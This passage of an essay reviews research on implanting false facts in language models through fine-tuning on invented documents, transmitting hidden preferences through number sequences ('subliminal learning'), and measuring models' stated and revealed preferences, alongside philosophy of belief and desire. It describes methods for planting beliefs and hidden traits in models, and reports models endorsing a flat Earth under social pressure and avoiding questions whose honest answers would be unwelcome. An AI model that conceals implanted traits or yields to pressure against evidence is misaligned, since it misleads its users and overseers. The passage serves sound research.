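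In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained probes to find the false ones among these 40 and 20 ordinary facts, and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that detecting a false fact with a probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement sounded.

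### Facts that would not take

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as the error when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is an in-between case of belief*.

The model's earlier training seems to have limited what later training could add. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the unmodified model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures of how well the facts were implanted, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation. The model's direct answers about a fact's plausibility were much weaker predictors.

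Training generally implanted plausible facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while the implantation of egregious ones kept improving with more. When the researchers trained on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the fact less in related tasks. It apparently had to be trained on a fact in many settings before it would apply it in new ones.

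### A fact switched on by the prompt

Fine-tuning a separate model for every fact is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any statement placed inside a special tag in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it, and then tested the model on new facts.

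An answer counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%.

In one test, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this, assumed that the year was 2023 and answered 28. It treated the fact as something it had long known, although the source was in its context. This is nearly the reverse of behaviour outlasting its reason, because when the tag was removed, the model's belief rate was no higher than before training.

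Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the model would keep its position on these facts when a user asked if it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. It did so more often than the original model prompted with the same facts, but less often than models fine-tuned on a single fact. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on the fact about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of its apparent belief was only obedience to the tag.

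Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the smaller model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. Its scores rose, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned not to mention its source. They therefore translated activity from the middle of the network into words and counted those such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's activity produced many of these words when it processed a false fact. The trained model's activity produced about as few as it did for true facts, so it lacked at least this sign of disbelief.

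### People forget their evidence too

A person may believe that broccoli is healthy without being able to say where they learned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* points out that people cannot remember the evidence for many of their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief even after learning that its original grounds were inadequate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is reasonable.

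Gilbert Harman argued that it is often rational to keep a belief after forgetting the justification for it. He rejected what he called the *foundations theory*, on which people should keep track of why they hold each belief and drop any belief whose justification they have lost. He argued that people can't remember most of their justifications and shouldn't try, since memory is limited and has better uses. If the foundations theory were right, most of what people believe would be irrational, which he thought absurd. He preferred a *coherence theory*, on which people may keep a belief unless they have a positive reason to give it up.

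When psychologists give people false information in experiments and later tell them that it was false, many participants go on believing what they inferred from it. His view has the uncomfortable consequence that this looks rational, because people who need not keep track of their grounds for a belief may not realise that it depended on the false information. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more intuitive judgement that these people are irrational, and explains such cases differently.

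Alvin Goldman imagined Sally, who read about the benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. A year later she still believes in them but has forgotten the article. Goldman held that her belief is justified, although nothing now in her mind is evidence for it. Her confidence and her knowledge that her memory is generally reliable can't explain why, because she would have both if she had read the claim in a disreputable paper, and Goldman thought her belief would then be unjustified. On his view, whether her belief is justified therefore depends on how she acquired it.

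This supports *preservationism*, the view that a justified belief normally stays justified for as long as memory preserves it. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, describes the view as an unchallenged orthodoxy and argues against it, partly with evidence from psychology. McGrath, in *The justification of memory beliefs*, suggests that the debate has conflated whether a belief had good origins with whether the person is now justified in keeping it. Someone who learned a falsehood from a tabloid and has forgotten the source might be justified in keeping the belief despite its bad origins.

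These philosophers all agree that Sally believes broccoli is healthy, and disagree only about whether her belief is justified. So the fact that Llama no longer has its training documents is not by itself a reason to deny that it believes cakes bake at 450°F, though it might affect whether that belief is reasonable.

### Is a model's missing source like a person's?

People can judge a source before they believe it. To test whether training is also sensitive to the source, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. This made no clear difference to how well the training implanted the false facts. Consistency and direct statements of the fact mattered much more.

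That makes it hard to apply preservationism, which needs an original justification to preserve. One could argue that 40,000 documents in agreement are excellent evidence, and that the model could not have discovered that they all came from the same few researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare people who control a model's training data to the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. Many philosophers think a demon's victim can have justified beliefs, since the victim reasons well from misleading evidence. But it isn't clear that a model reasons from its training documents at all while a program adjusts its weights to predict them.

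A closer human parallel than Sally may be someone who grew up in a village where everybody repeated the same false story about the next village. This person never considered whether the source of the story was reliable, and didn't learn it on any particular occasion that they could later forget. We would still say that they believe the story, but we might hesitate to say that they were ever justified in believing it.

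People and models also differ in how they can correct such a belief. Telling Llama that it had just been fine-tuned on something false resembles a psychologist telling participants that the information was invented. On Harman's view, a person might reasonably keep the belief if they didn't realise that the correction affected it. This defence applies less well to Llama, which generally gave the false answer even though it had been instructed not to rely on what it had been taught when answering the next question.

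If a user does persuade the model, the correction lasts only as long as the conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists the problem of *forgotten defeat*, in which someone has a good reason to give up a belief, keeps the belief and then forgets the reason. The fine-tuned model is in a similar position at the start of each new conversation, except that its weights never recorded the correction.

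### Four criteria for a belief

The implanted fact still has to qualify as a belief, whatever its justification. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling something inside a language model a representation of belief. A model can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires that the representation mostly marks true statements as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. This applies to the model's way of marking truth in general and not to each belief, so it doesn't rule out a false belief about cakes. Once researchers know how a model marks Paris as the capital of France, they can check whether it marks the cake statement in the same way. Slocum and colleagues did this with their first probe, which they trained on general knowledge.

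Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but reasonableness is harder to test, and the truth of the beliefs, rather than their reasonableness, would explain the model's success. They add that reasonableness might be the better standard for a model trained on specially made data. It seems fairer, for example, when developers have trained a model on 40,000 invented documents about cakes.

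**Coherence** requires the representation to be logically consistent and not to depend on wording. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect belief with over 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences, so the probes had found something other than truth. The cake fact does fairly well, because the probe classed 450°F as true and 350°F as false. The gravity fact does badly, at least in the model's behaviour, because the model both uses the law and labels it an error.

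**Uniformity** requires that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. A probe trained on general knowledge also worked on most of the implanted facts, which is evidence that they meet this requirement. The stricter probes found a difference between the less plausible implanted facts and genuine knowledge that held across subjects, which is evidence that those facts do not meet it.

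**Use** requires that the model rely on the representation when it writes. Llama plainly used the fact about cakes when it wrote code for an oven. But, as in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the activity the probe reads.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria on a range of models. Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well, and their behaviour changed reliably when the researchers pushed their internal activity along the direction that a probe had found. Their coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. The results were best in single *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according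 to some standard theories, such as a minimal functionalism.

This method would fill the gap in the case for implanted facts. Researchers could take the model trained to believe that the correct baking temperature is higher than it really is, push its activity towards "false" whenever it processes that temperature, and ask again for the oven code. If the new code set the oven to 350°F, the representation would meet the criterion of use.

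Budding's account of *tacit knowledge* fits these cases without requiring the model to store the fact as a sentence. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, she distinguishes tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, such as a database entry, and from merely behaving as if one followed a rule. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if an internal structure corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour it describes, even though nobody could simply read the rule off. This would explain why changing one part of a network so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin can also lead it to place the tower near the Brandenburg Gate. A representationalist could also look for such a structure when no note remains in an agent's files. Because knowledge must be true and the Eiffel Tower isn't in Berlin, "tacit belief" would be a better name for what the edited model has.

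### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model can't settle what it believes. Their main worry is what the philosopher Michael Bratman called *acceptance*. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and build the whole case on that basis without believing it. This acceptance guides the lawyer's actions, covers many subjects and has to be coherent, so it would do well on most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

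Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by comparing behaviour in different settings. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A lawyer who treats a client as innocent when defending them stops doing so when deciding whether to lend them money. Friedman and Duede think current probes are far too coarse to detect such a difference. A probe might also have found a different property, such as being widely believed by experts, that nearly always coincides with truth in the test questions.

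They recommend starting with behaviour and varying the conversation, the tools available to the model and what it can see of earlier exchanges. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits said that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Goldstein and Levinstein take nearly the opposite view. They argue that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings and should make full use of it.

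Slocum and colleagues' results give Friedman and Duede a good example. The first probe Slocum's team used gave similar results for prompted models and models trained on documents, so anyone relying on it would have credited both with the same belief. The difference appeared only when the team argued with the models, and the prompted ones tended to drop the fact.

Behaviour can also mislead, particularly when developers have trained a model to produce the behaviour used as evidence. Sutradhar and Roger had rewarded their model for not mentioning its source, so its silence about the source meant little, and they examined its internal activity instead. This supports the conclusion that behavioural and internal evidence can each expose errors in the other, which is a weaker conclusion than Friedman and Duede's.

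In a control that bears on acceptance, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The model trained on documents kept to the false fact under scrutiny, so it was not simply pretending in the same way. A better test would vary the stakes. The researchers could ask for an oven setting for a story about a bakery, then for a real order of 500 wedding cakes, and see whether the model becomes more cautious about recommending 450°F.

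Resistance to argument is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues count it as a sign of deep belief, but if Helton is right that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, a model that never changes its answer has no belief. A good measure would therefore test whether the model keeps its answer when someone merely insists it is wrong, and changes it when it reads evidence such as a bakery's records of cakes that burned at 450°F.

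### Do models have core beliefs?

People hold some beliefs so firmly that they keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. Someone who loses a debate with a sceptic, for example, still thinks they have hands. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, call such beliefs *core* and distinguish them from beliefs a person is merely certain of. A belief is core if much else depends on it. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would disrupt all counting and measuring, whereas giving up the belief that a friend lives in Germany would change little.

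The tests covered five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that the capital of Spain is Madrid, not Barcelona. Each conversation used the same 20 kinds of pressure in the same order. Some were appeals to friendship or trust. Others were claims that a model has only statistics from its training data and can't really know anything, or attempts to use the model's earlier concessions against it. None included specific evidence against the proposition, so a model had no good reason to give it up.

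Sokol and colleagues tried this on eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Every model at some point endorsed the falsehood or withheld judgement, the older ones typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. GPT-4o went further and explained how the horizon and the Sun would work on a flat Earth.

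Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship and let the conversation fail rather than agree. Philosophical arguments worked better on them. They typically conceded that their confidence was only a matter of statistics, applied this to the proposition in question, and then withdrew the proposition. A person who loses an argument to a sceptic can admit that the argument is unanswerable and keep the belief anyway, but no model did this at the point of giving way.

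The standard was severe, however. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times, which gives 100 answers for each model and proposition, and they counted a model as giving way if even one answer endorsed the falsehood or withheld judgement. They did not test people, some of whom might also give way after 20 rounds of such pressure. Nor did they test less important beliefs in the same way, so the models' answers about arithmetic may still be harder to change than their answers about a friend's address. The results show that these propositions were not immune to pressure, but not that the models have no core beliefs.

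The implanted fact about cakes survived a debate, but that does not show that it is more firmly held than the shape of the Earth. The debate lasted four turns and relied on contradictions, whereas Sokol and colleagues' conversations lasted 20 and relied mainly on trust and general doubt. The models were also different. To compare the two facts, researchers would have to put the same model through the same conversation about each.

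Egregiously false facts are hard to implant, which suggests another way to look for core beliefs, by testing how difficult they are to replace through training. If much of what a model has learned depends on the ordinary law of gravity, a false law of gravity should be harder to implant than a false fact about a golfer's decision, and in Slocum and colleagues' experiments it was. Even if a belief is central in this sense, a model might abandon it in a conversation, which doesn't change the weights.

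## Preferences that training leaves in language models

The documents that led Llama to recommend 450°F for cakes repeatedly stated the false temperature. Fine-tuning can also change a model's preferences about things its training data never mention. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a favourite animal from lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Such a model favours the animal without ever having had a reason to.

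### A favourite animal learned from numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the *teacher*, to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, and fine-tune a second copy, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instructions about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" far more often than before, sometimes with a pun ("Purrfect!").

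Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the link between a teacher model's favourite animal and the numbers it writes is usually an accident. A network's weights contain many connections that reflect nothing it has learned about the world, and some of these happen to link an animal to certain numbers. A link could also be meaningful. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. To test their explanation, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same altered copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful links but create more accidental ones. The students' shift towards the teacher's animal became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that accidental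 links are the only cause.

Their explanation fits two earlier findings. The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start as the same model, and only a copy would have the same accidental connections. It also disappears when researchers shuffle the numbers within each answer, although shuffling would leave a surplus of nines intact. Other researchers had proposed that particular words and numbers are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't depend on this entanglement. They traced most of the effect to the few places where the teacher writes a different number than the model would otherwise have written.

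It is still puzzling that the student comes to favour cats and doesn't just learn to write certain numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let p(y | x, s) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to question *x* under instructions *s*. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

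−log p(y | x, s)

over the training data, which is low when the model finds the teacher's answers unsurprising. Hu and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and asked which instructions would make this average lowest. They proved that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the answer is the instructions the teacher actually had. In their experiments the average was 0.523 with no instructions and 0.410 with the original ones. A student can therefore predict the numbers well by behaving as if somebody had told it to love cats.

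Hu and colleagues also built a program that searches for the teacher's instructions using only the numbers. In their main test, 18 of the 20 instructions it found named the right animal. It often succeeded even with numbers that had hardly changed the student's favourite animal, so a student doesn't always learn the information the numbers contain.

### Is the effect an artefact?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of *LoRA*, a common fine-tuning technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA trains two smaller tables, one of 4,000 by *r* and one of *r* by 4,000, and adds a multiple of their product to the original. If *r*, called the *rank*, is 8, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

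In a Qwen model, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Each was weaker at higher and lower ranks. A preference for dolphins never appeared, and when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the model showed no preference for any of the animals.

The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a standard opening line that identified the student as ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same line in place, 13.0% with no such line, and 0.9% with a line that identified it as Qwen. In students trained with the Qwen line, most of the effect came from how the correction changed the processing of the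 word "Qwen".

"LoRA artefact" is too narrow a description of the effect. Hu and colleagues produced a stronger effect without LoRA by training only the table that converts words into numbers for the network. This worked even in Llama models that had hardly responded to the usual method. Hadley and Gultepe used LoRA with more data and different settings, and got one of the same Llama models to name the teacher's animal almost every time. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, and it seems to depend on which weights the training can change and how it changes them.

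The student names cats, which is a stated preference, but if it prefers them it should also pick a task about cats over a similar one about dogs. If it did so under many different instructions, a dispositionalist would say that it prefers cats, even though it has never had a reason to. The same was true of the purchasing assistant that avoided a supplier because an engineer had mistyped a code. The wolf-loving student does badly by this standard, because its preference nearly disappears when it is told that it is a different company's model.

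The student may also carry a trace of how researchers influenced its teacher. Hadley and Gultepe added a fixed pattern to some teachers' internal activity instead of giving them instructions about animals. Students of these teachers developed a similar pattern at the same layer of the network. Students of instructed teachers did not, although they named the animal about as often. On the causal theory, this is still not memory, because the student never experienced what happened to the teacher.

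### Twenty models choose their work

A model can state a favourite without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required models to carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. The researchers use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and leave open whether the models feel anything.

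In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, for example sorting 20 or 40 words. Three kinds of task were tedious: sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that needed equally long answers, so length alone doesn't explain their choices.

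The second experiment offered models pairs of questions. Most came from the website Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions. To create these, Wang and colleagues first had the models write 400 essays about anything they liked. A model classed 84% of the essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. Another program then used the essays to write questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other kind. The gap between a model's most and least preferred kinds was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. At a gap of 600, the model would choose the preferred kind about 97% of the time.

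Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Such a question scored 310 points lower than an otherwise comparable one, so a model would choose it over the other about one time in seven. In the third experiment, which used realistic work assignments, models tended to choose scientific and technical work and avoid real estate. They agreed less with one another about assignments than about questions.

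Part of the attraction of the leisure questions may be their wording. Programs wrote them, whereas members of the public wrote the Quora questions they were compared with, and Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions. Researchers could test this explanation by having a program rewrite the Quora questions in the same style.

### Does training explain the preferences?

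Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. The models dislike tedious work, even though developers reward them for doing it and customers pay for it. Developers also train many models intensively to write code, but the models would rather answer abstract questions than troubleshoot. The models also dislike real estate, and nothing obvious in their training explains why.

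This shows at most that developers didn't aim for these preferences. Models first learn from human writing, in which people complain about dull work far more often than they praise it. Wang and colleagues had no access to models from earlier in training, so they couldn't tell which stage produced which preference.

The aversion to tedium might follow from an ordinary training objective. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones had right and wrong answers. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without a mistake 45% of the time, and a list of 160 only 20% of the time. A model that has learned to seek correct answers would therefore do better by choosing the shorter list. To distinguish this preference for correct answers from a dislike of tedium, researchers could offer a dull task in which mistakes are impossible, such as a choice between writing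 any 80 numbers and writing any 160.

Of these findings, models' avoidance of unwelcome truths comes closest to a preference that has outlasted its reason. Companies often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this once made models flatter their users. Developers have since discouraged flattery, but the same tendency may survive as a reluctance to take on questions where an honest answer would disappoint. If so, a model may avoid such questions even in an experiment where nobody will rate its answer.

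### What consistent choices show

Suppose a model can explain a concept, repair a program or recommend a kettle, and it chooses explaining over repairing and repairing over recommending. If it also chooses explaining over recommending, its choices fit a ranking. If it instead chooses recommending over explaining, they form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. Somebody could exploit a model with cyclic preferences if it would pay a penny for each swap to a task it prefers. Starting with recommending, it would pay to swap to repairing, then to explaining, then back to recommending, and end up three pence poorer.

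Three pairs allow eight patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions. These models also had stronger preferences and were generally more averse to tedium. The link between capability and aversion to tedium was clearest in models that always reason before answering, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine models. Across nine models that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58 and could be due to chance.

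Some models often chose whichever option came first. Because Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, a model that always did this would produce cycles a quarter of the time. Its choices would follow a fixed rule but wouldn't reflect any preference about the work. When they excluded the models with a strong bias of this kind, the link between capability and consistency weakened somewhat for questions and was no longer significant for work assignments. They argue that the original results are more representative because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is a reasonable way to measure coherence, but it doesn't show that capable models have clearer opinions about work.

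Choices can be consistent without expressing a preference. A program that always picked the task whose title came first alphabetically would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But renaming the tasks could change its choices, whereas a preference for explaining things should stay the same when only the titles change.

Forcing a choice can also make indifference look like a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and let them answer "equal" or "depends". It left these answers out of the models' rankings and reported their frequency separately. *Social Priors* (2026) added the option of doing neither task. It also varied who would benefit from the work, so that in some versions a user needed it and in others nobody would read it. This variation could show whether the aversion to tedium gives way to another goal when a user needs the result, or never weakens and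 is more like a habit.

### Four rooms full of letters

If a model says it would like to discuss philosophy and then does so when given the chance, each result makes the other more credible. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for such agreement in several of Anthropic's models. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, 100 times in each of three wordings, and identified the topics it named most often.

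Tagliabue and Dung then let the model explore a virtual building with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters about one subject: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The model toured all four rooms first so that it knew its options. In later sessions, they attached costs and rewards to the rooms to see whether the model would change its behaviour.

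The models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behaviour, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. The models named their favourite topics in separate conversations, so they couldn't see those answers while exploring and stick to them, as Gemma did with its visible answers about latitude. But each model could see up to 100 of its past actions while exploring, so its later visits to a room may partly have copied earlier ones. This problem is less likely to affect Wang and colleagues' results, because their models made each choice separately.

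A second experiment gave less consistent results. Tagliabue and Dung gave the models a questionnaire about things like autonomy and purpose in life, and varied the prompt without changing its meaning. The models' answers generally changed too, although not at random. A model's choice of topics therefore seems to be better evidence of its preferences than its description of how its life is going.

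A model's words and behaviour could also agree because they share a source other than a preference. Training might have made certain topics likely in any text a chatbot writes, whether it is answering a question or choosing a room. Tagliabue and Dung recognise that their results are weak evidence under stricter conceptions of preference.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off supports one such stricter conception. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to end the silence, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on. Quinn was arguing against the theory that a desire is only a disposition to act, and that having one gives a person some reason to act on it. He thought the man had no reason at all to turn on a radio, so the theory must leave something out. In his view, wanting something normally involves seeing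 something good in it. If that is right, the man may not really want the radios on.

One reply is that basic desires need no further reason. David Hume pointed out that a man may say he exercises to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but if asked why he hates pain, he has no further answer. Every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and the man with the radios merely stops in an unusual place.

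A defender of Quinn can answer that having no further reason for wanting something is different from seeing nothing good in it. People who hate pain find it bad in itself, whereas the man in Quinn's example finds nothing good or bad about radios. For people, much of this difference lies in how pain feels. We have to leave open whether a language model has feelings, so for a model, "seeing something good" must mean something that shows in its behaviour or internal workings.

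We could tell a desire from a mere tendency by the man's behaviour if his tendency began to shape the rest of his life. He might buy batteries, visit friends who forget to turn their radios on, or give up a free evening to reach a radio that was off. Bennett's unity condition would then favour explaining his actions by a desire, since they would have little in common except their result. As Quinn describes him, though, he responds to one cue with one movement.

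The student that names cats does little more than name them. The aversion to tedium covers three quite different tasks, but the model did the same thing in each, choosing a shorter list. The taste for leisure has more support because it appears both in what models write when free to write anything and in what they choose among alternatives. However, when Wang and colleagues gave the models tools and free time, the models' interests diverged. Some drew mathematical patterns while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, which a single desire for contemplation doesn't predict well.

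Asking a model why it prefers a task is of little use, since models readily invent reasons for choices they never made. Internal evidence may help more. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an *evaluative representation*, which marks something as good or bad for the model. For example, a representation of ice cream as good is evaluative, while a representation of it as cold is only descriptive. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between the tasks in thousands of pairs, then trained a probe to predict its preferences from its internal activity. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's preferences.

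The pattern the probe found also affected the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues added the pattern while the model processed one task and subtracted it while the model processed the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Telling the model that it adored cheese raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, though it had not been trained to do so.

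Quinn could reply that something in the man's brain must also mark a silent radio as the thing to act on. The pattern in Gemma does more than that, because it places thousands of different tasks on one scale and changes with the text the model has just processed. But it doesn't show what is good about any of the tasks. In a larger Qwen model, Gilg and colleagues could predict choices in the same way but not control them.

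How much this matters depends on whether one wants to predict an agent's behaviour or to know what is good for it. Stalnaker's definition of desire would count both the man and the models as having desires, and the man's disposition is enough to predict what he will do around radios. Quinn's objection has more force against Tagliabue and Dung's assumption that satisfying a model's preferences tends to be good for it, since few people would think that filling the man's house with switched-off radios would benefit him.

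### Is the model only playing a character?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of chatbots as playing characters. A reader can predict what Hamlet will do from his beliefs and desires without thinking that Hamlet exists. Similarly, a user can say that a chatbot wants to help without supposing that anything really has that desire. On this view, the taste for leisure might belong to a thoughtful character the model portrays.

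Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes three positions. The first is that language models are mindless machines and nobody should attribute mental states to them. The second is that such attributions are useful fictions. Shanahan and colleagues recommend role play mainly as a way of talking about models, and avoid the stronger claim that models have no mental states. The third, which Shevlin favours, is that models may be minimal agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps little else.

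Fiction explains some of what models write about themselves. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, Claude promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had no body, so attributing this intention to it would not help predict its behaviour.

The comparison between chatbots and actors has a weakness. An improvising actor can play an angry man convincingly because the actor really intends to and knows how angry people behave. If there is nobody behind the chatbot's character, it is unclear why predictions based on the character's beliefs and desires succeed. Shevlin also finds this objection in work by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, and Shanahan and colleagues recognise it themselves. A critic may answer that the model mindlessly stitches together pieces of human writing. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which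 each player adds to a drawing while seeing only part of the rest, and the result may look like a creature that nobody designed. Shevlin thinks this fits early models better than current ones, which keep a steady character, use tools and take in new information.

The reply gives some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to whatever produces the character, but these need not match the character's. An actor who plays a miser wants to give a good performance, not to hoard gold. Similarly, a model might have no aversion to tedium but portray an assistant who has one. Wang and colleagues doubt this explanation because developers train models to play a helpful assistant, who should be happy to sort words. But human writing contains plenty of helpful people who find sorting dull.

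An interpretationist can reply more directly that if the actor playing the miser took real gold home every night and never spent it, it would be pointless to insist that only the character was greedy. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments actually chose the shorter list and did the work, rather than just portraying somebody who chose it. If attributing an aversion to tedium to the models predicts such choices in new cases, that is enough for an interpretationist to call the aversion a preference. A representationalist would still want to know what inside the model produces the choices.

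Shevlin also explains why this argument works better for desires than for some other states. Concepts such as nausea are *deep* because they refer to a particular mechanism as well as its effects, while belief and desire are *shallow* because people attribute them mainly from stable patterns of behaviour. A critic might object that, by this standard, a chess computer wants to win. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are only about chess, whereas a language model's cover nearly everything people write about and can combine to guide action in the world.

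### Weights, character or conversation

Even if the preference is real, it remains unclear what has it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three candidates for the mind, if there is one: the *virtual instance*, which is roughly the model as it runs through a single conversation; the character within that conversation; and the same character across all the conversations in which the model produces it. They argue for the virtual instance because, as the model writes, its later processing draws on its earlier processing in a way that resembles psychological continuity. But they also consider both character views promising.

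When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be evil, its preferences among tasks became slightly opposed to those of its usual assistant character, with a correlation of −0.15. A probe trained only on the assistant still weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. If the probe had tracked only the assistant's preferences, the correlation would have been negative. Changing the internal pattern also controlled the choices of all six characters the researchers tested in this way.

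These characters seem to share part of the machinery in the model's weights for ranking tasks, but what the model favours depends on the character. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single underlying agent whose preferences show through every character. The sharing has limits. When they compared a Qwen model's usual assistant with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, a probe trained on one was almost useless for the other.

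One preference may belong to a conversation, another to a character and another to the model as a whole. Experimenters can find out which by changing one thing at a time. If a preference disappears in a new conversation with the same character, it belonged to the conversation, as GPT-4o's opinion of Putin probably did after it had written an essay about him. If it lasts through new conversations but changes when the model plays another character, it belongs to the character. The taste for leisure appeared in many separate conversations, so it doesn't belong to just one of them, but Wang and colleagues tested only the models' default characters, so it could belong to either the character or the model. A preference that survived every change of character would be the best candidate for a preference of the model as a whole.

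The wolf-loving student shows why such tests need care. Training changed its weights for every conversation, but its liking for wolves appeared mainly when its instructions called it ChatGPT. The same could happen with a purchasing assistant that a company has fine-tuned on a summer of orders from other suppliers. If the administrator renamed the assistant and it ordered from the avoided supplier when offered the choice, the avoidance might seem to have gone, but it could return as soon as somebody restored the old name.

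## Agents that keep following a withdrawn instruction or an outdated note

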